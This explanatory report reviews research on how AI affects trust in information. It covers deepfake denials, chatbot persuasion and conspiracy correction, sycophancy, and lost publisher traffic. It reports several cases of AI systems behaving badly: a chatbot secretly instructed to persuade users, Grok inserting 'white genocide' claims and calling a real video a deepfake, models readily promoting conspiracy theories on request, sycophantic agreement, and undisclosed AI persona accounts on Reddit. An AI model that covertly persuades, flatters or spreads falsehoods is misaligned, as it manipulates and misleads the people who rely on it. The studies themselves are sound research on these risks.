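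It's also unclear how much of the dividend comes from deepfakes or "fake news". In one of the experiments, claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial that didn't mention it, and politicians were denying things long before generative AI. Trust in the media didn't fall when politicians made false claims instead of staying silent, which is evidence against link 2, at least after a single exposure. In another experiment, adding a fact-check removed the politician's gain.

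Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely dismissing evidence as fake can benefit a politician even when the evidence is video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake.

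Participants rated the politician's leadership ability higher when the politician falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake than when the politician apologized. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.39 and 2.97 in one case, and 4.07 and 3.01 in the other. This is a large effect, nearly one standard deviation. The false claim also made participants more inclined to think the video was manipulated, although their average answers were fairly close to "undecided". Trust in the media was about the same whether participants had read the false claim or the apology. Participants who thought the video was manipulated did tend to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and the distrust may have come first.

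Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared the false claim with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms the misconduct. Much of the difference in leadership ratings may therefore reflect the damage done by confessing. In the German data, only about a sixth of it (0.20 of 1.22 points) was explained by the belief that the video was manipulated. However, the choice of comparison probably doesn't fully explain why the two teams' results differ. Schiff and colleagues tested an apology once, for a written scandal, and the claim of misinformation beat it by only 0.10 standard deviations.

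Other differences between the studies could matter. Deepfakes had improved and become better known by 2024. Many of the American participants had some memory of the clips they saw, which may have made a denial less believable, while the Germans saw strangers they could never vote for. The type of scandal may also have helped the liars in the German study, because slowing down a recording can make a sober speaker sound drunk. A better test would show the same new video to a politician's own voters and compare a deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology.

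### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

In the numerical example, lying benefits the liar once people believe that fakes are common. Public warnings about deepfakes can produce that belief. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two online experiments in 2020. For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Above the video, some participants saw a warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

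The warning made participants more likely to call the video a deepfake, whether or not it was one. On a seven-point scale, suspicion rose by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real video. The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share of participants who thought the footage was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion.

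Participants saw the warning directly above the clip, and the researchers didn't measure how long its effect lasted. Other kinds of instruction may work better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. To avoid adding to the liar's dividend, such training must also leave people able to recognise genuine videos, because people who become suspicious of every video will reject real evidence along with the fakes.

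### The Netanyahu videos

In March 2026, during the second week of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, rumours spread online that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how ordinary events fed the rumours, such as his absence from a meeting and a cancelled visit by American envoys. He gave a televised briefing on 12 March. Social media users shared a blurry still from it in which part of his palm looked like a sixth finger, and concluded that AI had made the video to hide his death.

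Netanyahu then tried to prove that he was alive. On 15 March he posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Doubters replied that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The next day he posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors, and the doubters pointed to a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger.

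Tools people use to check claims made the confusion worse. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called the six fingers "a classic AI artifact" and later labelled the café video a deepfake. X users attached a warning about the vanishing ring through Community Notes, a system for adding context to posts. Three expert teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation in the café video. They attributed the odd pixels around the cup to its contrast with Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background to a phone's portrait mode.

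Ordinary flaws like these can make real footage less believable. In one of the three experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), viewers found an educational video less credible when the researchers had added a ghostly double image to it. Video compression distorts a picture differently, but it may have a similar effect, especially on people looking for signs of AI.

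In this episode, Netanyahu was telling the truth and had trouble convincing people, like the innocent politician in the numerical example. Nobody was using a false denial to escape blame. Chowdhury concludes that each new video only increased doubt, but the evidence is a record of what people posted. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. That figure may include jokes and corrections, and it can't show how many people believed the rumour or whether anyone trusted the Israeli government less because of it.

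### Doubt in Sudan

Sudan has been at war since April 2023, when fighting broke out between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Trust in the country's media was already low after decades of authoritarian rule. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) found that AI-generated disinformation was still fairly rare in Sudan but that false accusations of AI use were prominent.

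In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him discussing the 2018 revolution and other politicians. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that 91% expressed distrust and 2% believed him. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate several people interrupting one another, with local slang and private jokes. Others considered Ardol a liar.

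The same method gave a similar result for a recording that really was fake, in which a cloned voice of the army's commander appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust, but mentions of AI made up only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave. Most objected to the person who had posted the recording or to his account of the war. Some accepted the recording as real and defended what the commander seemed to say. Commenters might well have believed a fake that suited their politics. The most-liked replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

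False claims about Hemedti were much more successful. Supporters of the army spread the story that he had died early in the war and that every later video of him was fake. When Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the rumour, 47% of the 378 respondents who had seen a later video of him disbelieved it or weren't sure. Many of them had reason to want the story to be true, either as punishment for Hemedti or as an end to the war, whereas few people had any reason to want Ardol to be innocent.

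Trust matters in both cases, but its role is almost the reverse of its role in link 2. People already distrusted politicians and the media, and this distrust influenced which recordings they accepted. Mohamed didn't measure whether the disputes lowered trust further. If they did, Sudan would show a loop in which low trust makes true information easier to reject, and the resulting confusion lowers trust again.

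### What courts, journalists and investigators lose

Guilty people have always been able to blame someone else. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares the claim that AI made the evidence with what lawyers call the "Some Other Dude Did It" defence. Generative AI lets people use this defence against recordings. Making the claim takes only a sentence, but answering it may require the original file, the device, platform records and an expert witness.

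The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, is especially exposed to false claims that real evidence is fake, because much of its evidence comes from phones and social media. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) points out that such a claim can be useful even if the judges reject it, since it may delay the trial or lead them to give a genuine video less weight. Requiring a full forensic examination of every recording would add to the delay. But if judges ignored these objections until someone had proved forgery, a defendant who couldn't afford experts would be unable to challenge a video that really was fake.

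Dashti proposes a procedure in three stages. The side that offers a recording first explains where it came from and how it was stored. The side that objects must then give a concrete reason to doubt that recording, such as an editing history that contradicts the official account. The existence of deepfakes is not enough. If the reason is good, the judges can order disclosure or expert analysis, give the recording less weight or exclude it.

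But the ICC's statute forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused. Dashti answers that defendants would only have to give a reason for a closer look, not prove that the recording is fake. If they gave none, the prosecution would still have to prove its case. This seems a fair compromise as long as the defence can examine the original file. Dashti adds that judges should not reject an objection as vague when the other side holds the material needed to make it specific. The procedure is untested because no ICC chamber has yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

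Officials can make the same mistake as the public. Ternovski and colleagues recount how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence that the video had been altered. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a politician could weaken a written report by falsely calling it misinformation, but usually not a video. If video becomes as easy to deny as text, journalists will lose this advantage. They will need independent confirmation even of events that everyone can watch, and some true stories will come out late or not at all. Human rights investigators already do some of this extra checking. Sam Gregory, who directs the video-evidence organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that groups now verify footage of conflicts before anyone has disputed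 it, because they expect the people it incriminates to call it AI-generated.

### Provenance records

Provenance records are meant to make verification easier. A camera or program attaches signed data to a file that records what created it and how it was later edited. Software can then check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the data. The most prominent standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). However, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes, a valid record shows how a file was made, not whether the event it depicts took place. A photo of a staged scene, for example, can have a valid record.

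Provenance records can also make people doubt genuine files that lack one. Suppose again that viewers think 10 in 100 damaging videos are fake, and that no fake carries a valid record. If 54 of the 90 genuine videos carry one, viewers can be sure of those. That leaves 36 genuine videos and 10 fakes, so confidence that a video without a record is genuine falls from 90% to 78%. If 81 genuine videos carry a record, only 9 genuine ones remain without one, alongside the 10 fakes, and confidence falls to 47%. Greater use of provenance records would therefore help people with suitable equipment but hurt witnesses who have an old phone or send the video through an app that removes the data.

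A court can partly avoid this by asking whether a record should have existed. Dashti would treat a missing record as neutral in most cases, particularly for older footage, reposted files and material from war zones. In effect, judges would compare a witness's video only with others made in similar conditions. Social media users rarely know enough about a video's history to do the same.

In The American Prospect (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, advised political campaigns to add provenance data to their genuine videos and press releases. Voters could then check that a message came from the candidate. Provenance data would do little about the liar's dividend, because the most damaging recordings usually come from someone else, such as a guest with a phone at a private dinner, and the campaign has no reason to authenticate them.

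Provenance data would not have settled the Netanyahu dispute either. A signature from his office would have shown that the office released the café video, but doubters thought the office had forged it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the general point that several signs of authenticity from one issuer should not count as independent evidence. The best available evidence came from the café. According to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026), the café confirmed the visit to Reuters and supplied its own photographs and surveillance footage.

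## Chatbots that persuade and chatbots that correct

A chatbot can ask a person why they hold a view, respond to that reason, and continue for as long as the person keeps typing, whereas a deepfake shows every viewer the same thing. Chatbots can use this ability to spread a false belief or to correct one, so this section covers experiments on both. Most of these experiments test link 1 of the chain, whether AI changes the quality of information, and few measure trust in institutions.

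### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Early fears centred on arguments tailored to the individual. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 received details such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

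*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a far larger study, found that tailoring matters little. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about political issues, 707 in all. They rated their agreement with a policy statement out of 100 before and after the conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. Giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points on average, while telling them to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training for persuasion also made models more persuasive, and with it a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Rules that covered only the largest developers would not cover such a model.

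The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share dropped from 78% to 62%. Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence. People apparently respond to the amount of evidence they are given, and a model that has to produce a lot of it makes more mistakes.

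Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI against people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and found further evidence that volume matters. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead disappeared even over debaters who had practised against it. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

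Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Link 3 concerns behaviour such as paying tax, so an experiment that records only opinions provides little evidence about it.

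### Persuasion in ordinary use

In these studies, researchers paid participants to discuss an assigned topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

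The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of this tenfold gap arose because four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Among people who saw the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice the effect for the whole group but a fifth of the open conversation's. The rest of the gap is probably because passing mentions persuade less. In a typical hidden-persuasion conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled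 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and journalists reported it within days.

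This is the best evidence so far that secretly instructing a popular chatbot would have only a modest effect on opinion, but the researchers kept their instructions restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. On the other hand, basic income was an easy subject, because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up in talk about jobs and money. Elections offer fewer opportunities to sway opinion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

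### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, participants each chose a conspiracy theory and discussed it briefly with GPT-4. The conversation reduced their belief in the theory by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This challenged a view many psychologists had held, that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as belonging to a group, and that evidence would therefore hardly change their minds.

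*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why it worked by removing possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, which averaged about 81 out of 100. They then talked with a chatbot and rated their confidence again.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief |
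|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot told to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| **Second experiment** | |
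| Standard conversation | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 points |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 points |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still have smaller effects. The version without evidence also lacked reasoned argument and references to sources, so "facts" here covers all three, which usually occur together.

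The conversation worked slightly better on people who trusted AI more. Across three pooled experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief. But belief still fell by 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct rumours about a distrusted institution, because it suggests that good evidence can work on people who are wary of its source. Still, in the second experiment, only 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the standard conversation.

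### The same ability in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and almost as effectively. Participants trusted generative AI more after the conversation, whichever side the chatbot had argued.

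The truth did have some advantages. When a second chatbot rebutted the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, somebody would first have to find the people who had been misled. Participants in the last experiment also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with each of the four models tested. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

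A simple instruction to GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped more. Belief then rose by just 4.6 points when it promoted a theory, while its corrections worked about as well as before. In some conversations, it started gathering accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining effect came largely from true statements chosen to mislead, which a fact-checker can't mark as false.

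Newer models differed greatly when told to promote the theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for it in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in 21% and usually argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points even among people the model was supposed to mislead. Whether a chatbot spreads falsehoods on request therefore depends heavily on its developer's choices, and regulators can test those choices and write rules about them.

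Another option is to warn users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation gave some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased. But suspicion could also make people resist corrections, much as warnings about deepfakes made viewers doubt real videos. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues saw no clear sign of this when they told participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, but they could have missed a modest drop in the corrections' effect.

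### AI verdicts on the news

AI can also influence beliefs without a conversation, by rating what other people publish. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, and others saw labels from Ground News, a company that classifies the political bias of news coverage. The researchers also randomly varied the number of likes, shares and comments. ChatGPT's assessments affected how accurate people thought a headline was and how willing they were to share it, but the number of likes, shares and comments had no significant effect on either.

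The comparison with institutions is less clear than the title suggests. On average, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did. But ChatGPT had similar effects across the political spectrum, while conservatives gave less weight to Ground News. People also rated the headlines that ChatGPT called accurate much higher than those it called inaccurate, but they might have doubted many of the "inaccurate" ones anyway.

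This influence is useful only if the verdicts are right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that chatbots' verdicts changed trust in headlines even when the verdicts were wrong.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade users politically. A more common problem may be sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged participants made them less so. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased.

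A chatbot's agreement can mislead even a careful user without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains this as a problem of selection, which a number puzzle illustrates. Suppose a user trying to discover a hidden rule guesses "consecutive even numbers", but the rule is "any even numbers". Ten possible sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one. When the user, who considers the two rules equally likely, asks a chatbot for an example, it offers 8, 10, 12.

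If the chatbot had picked at random from sequences that fit the real rule, this sequence would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10) as under the broad one (1 in 100). The user would then be right to raise their confidence in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example. But the chatbot chose examples to fit the user's guess, so they are not evidence for either rule. A person who suspects a ministry of corruption and sees only reports of its scandals, all of them true, would become overconfident for the same reason.

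In the paper's experiment with a puzzle of this kind, people who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule, including ones they didn't expect, did much better.

Developers have a commercial reason not to fix the problem. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots could reduce polarisation by expressing opinions people didn't expect from the chatbot's political side, but that users trusted AI less afterwards than they did when a chatbot from their own side agreed with them. It's still unclear whether agreement hardens views over months of use, because the political experiments covered only brief conversations and the number puzzle didn't involve politics.

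### A few models and many voices

Sycophancy would push people's opinions apart, but opinions might become more alike if millions of people consult the same few models. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared six models in 4,088 conversations and found that they shifted people's beliefs in very similar ways. The shifts also resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinion, so the models' shared influence could be beneficial.

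Similar shifts don't prove that opinion is narrowing. If everyone moved five points in the same direction, they would disagree as much as before. A test for narrowing would measure the spread of opinions, or the range of arguments people use, before and after they start relying on chatbots. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested something similar for fiction in a 2024 experiment. Writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. It is still a guess that public debate would narrow in the same way.

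AI could also make public debate look more varied or more united than it is, because one operator can run many AI social media accounts that pose as unconnected people. University of Zurich researchers secretly tested such accounts in 2024 and 2025 on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters, but the researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry from users.

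People on that forum want to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts had an unusually receptive audience. The accounts also didn't work together to make an opinion look popular, which is the main fear about coordinated personas. Hoq and colleagues found that likes and shares made no difference, but this is weak evidence against that fear, because counts under a headline are much less vivid than a dozen apparent neighbours who all say the same thing and reply to you.

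### What the experiments say about institutional trust

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views on policies, and most correction experiments measure belief in a particular theory. Few measure trust in an institution, and some of those that do address a different question. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), for example, tested how people react when the government itself uses AI. Trust in government rose when participants read about the benefits of using AI for routine tasks, but fell when they read about risks such as officials becoming dependent on the technology.

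Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, came closer to testing link 2, though with articles instead of conversations. Before the 2024 American election, 4,293 registered voters read an article promoting a false rumour, for instance that fraud had changed election results. About half had first read an AI-written article rebutting the rumour, and the rest had read one about office work. All rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately.

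Confidence fell from 6.62 to 6.25 among people who hadn't seen the rebuttal and from 6.69 to 6.52 among those who had. One false article seems to have lowered trust in the count slightly, which fits link 2, and the AI rebuttal prevented about half of the fall. Everyone read a false article, though, so some of the fall may have come from answering questions about fraud. A week later, the rebuttal's effect on confidence was no longer detectable, although people who had read it still believed the rumour less. The experiment didn't test the effect of reading such articles every week for years.

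Correcting a false belief doesn't necessarily restore trust either. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both experiments, talking with a chatbot about their own conspiracy theories lowered participants' belief in them by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot also raised trust in the official explanation by 5 points, but this was only about 2 points more than a plain list of known facts did, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust did not detectably rise in the Trump experiment, perhaps because investigators had not yet offered a clear explanation.

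## AI answers and the money that pays for news

A chatbot can correct a false belief only if it has accurate facts, and for recent events most of those facts come from reporters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news. Chatbots that answered 89% to 97% of the questions correctly with web search scored 51% to 61% without it, where guessing would have scored 20%.

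Someone who gets news from a chatbot's answer has less reason to visit the newspaper's website, where advertising helps pay for the reporting. If enough readers stop visiting, publishers earn less and do less reporting. Public information then gets worse even without fakes, so link 1 of the chain doesn't depend on them.

### A model of news as a business

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents an economic model of this problem. It treats news as a public good. Someone who reads an investigation can pass on its findings for free, so the publisher collects only part of its value. For a long time, advertising made up much of the difference, because advertisers paid to reach the readers that news attracted.

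Producers in the model are people or organisations that publish true or false information and earn money when others visit them. A false item costs a fraction, θ, of what a true one costs to produce, and each extra item costs more than the last. A share of consumers, ω, can tell true information from false and ignore the false, while the rest can't tell the difference. Both groups spend more time on news when there is more of it, but their time grows more slowly than the amount of news. A share of that time, λ, goes to intermediaries such as search engines and chatbots, and producers earn money only from the remaining 1 − λ. Information also goes out of date, so society's stock of it shrinks unless producers keep adding more.

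AI affects this market in four ways. First, it makes information easier to find, process and pass on. This lowers the cost of producing new information but makes being first with a story less valuable, so output could rise or fall. People may be better off initially because they can use more of what is already known, then worse off as the stock of information shrinks.

The second channel, lost visits, is always harmful in the model. As λ rises, producers publish less and the stock falls. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet point out that AI's mistakes currently limit this damage, because people who can't rely on an answer still consult the source. More accurate AI would therefore take more visits away from publishers.

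The other two channels concern lies. AI lowers θ by making false items cheaper relative to true ones. It could raise or lower ω, because it helps readers check claims but also helps liars make claims harder to check. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that the liars gain more, but they call this an open question.

Suppose consumers who can spot lies and those who can't value information equally. In the model, producers then publish no lies as long as the share of consumers who can spot lies, plus the cost of a false item as a fraction of the cost of a true one, is more than 1. If 60% of consumers can spot lies and a false item costs half as much as a true one, the sum is 1.1 and producers don't lie. If AI cuts the cost of a false item to 30% of the cost of a true one, the sum drops to 0.9 and, with the values used in the model's graphs, 59% of new information is false. If AI also helps consumers,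 so that 75% can spot lies, the sum rises to 1.05 and producers stop lying again.

Real publishers would probably react less abruptly than the model's producers, who have no reputations to protect. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a 2025 field experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted sources. The model also omits subscriptions, which make some publishers less dependent on advertising.

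### A worked example of lost visits

Suppose all published information is true and AI answers cut the share of news time people spend on publishers' own sites from 80% to 60%. Each story then earns a quarter less, and with the values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose for their graphs, publishers immediately produce a quarter less news.

The outcome depends on two opposing forces. News becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, which encourages publishers to produce more. But reporting also builds on earlier reporting, so it becomes more expensive as the stock of information shrinks. A court reporter with ten years of notes and contacts can explain a new case in an afternoon, while a newcomer might need a week. If the stock falls far enough, new reporting is no longer worth the expense.

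The table sets output and the stock at 100 before AI answers arrive and uses the same illustrative values.

| Share of news time on publishers' sites | Output immediately afterwards | Stock of information in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 75 | 81 |
| 50% | 63 | 57 |
| 49% | 61 | 0 |

Between 50% and 49%, the market goes from being damaged to eventually failing. This threshold depends on the curve chosen for the graphs, so it can't be used to predict when a real news market would fail. More generally, losses can look manageable for a long time before they become irreversible. Once the stock reaches zero in this example, bringing people back to publishers' sites doesn't revive the news, because producers have nothing to build on.

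### How many visits publishers lose

The best evidence on lost visits comes from an experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts on its results pages. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them and hid the summaries from another 374, chosen at random. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

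In searches that triggered an AI summary, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 outside links, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it. They clicked no outside links in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. Summaries appeared in about 42% of searches, so they reduced outside clicks across all searches by roughly 16%. Almost all of this loss came from summaries at the top of the page. People without summaries were just as satisfied.

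The experiment covered all kinds of websites, and news sites may lose less. Google turns off the summaries for some news searches, particularly those about breaking stories, but shows them in searches for background. But many of the sites the summaries cite depend on visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 61,212 cited pages and found visible advertising on just over half, though it did not measure lost income.

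Chatbots send people to other sites even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries came with a visit to an outside site, and that advertising-funded sites got a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of those from Google. The percentages overstate the difference for news because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website, such as drafting a letter.

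Publishers also lose visits if chatbot users search less. Five to seven months after households started using ChatGPT, their use of conventional search engines had fallen by about 39% of its earlier average, but they may have been changing their habits for other reasons. OpenAI created a better test in February 2025 when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall change in conventional searches among existing users who gained access, although households that had searched relatively little cut their searches by 36%.

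Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette notes that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about click-throughs, 4% of all respondents said they always or often went from a chatbot's answer to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. This doesn't contradict the much lower rate in the browsing data, because people may overstate how often they check sources and the browsing data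 also covered conversations unrelated to news.

The evidence that lost visits have already reduced reporting is weaker. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period began before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't account for the whole fall. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found no short-term fall in job advertisements for newsroom roles relative to other roles. The damage to reporting is still mostly a prediction, though publishers may cut jobs only after several bad years.

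### How accurate the answers are

Lost visits would matter less if people got reliable news from AI instead. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major inaccuracies (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

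The newer audit by Suzgun and colleagues, from February 2026, was more favourable. It used 2,100 questions based on BBC reports in six languages, most of them less than a day old. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, while GPT-5 answered 85% correctly. The two audits can't be used to measure how much chatbots improved in between, because a chatbot can pick the right option and still cite the wrong source or leave out essential context, which the EBU counted as problems. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words.

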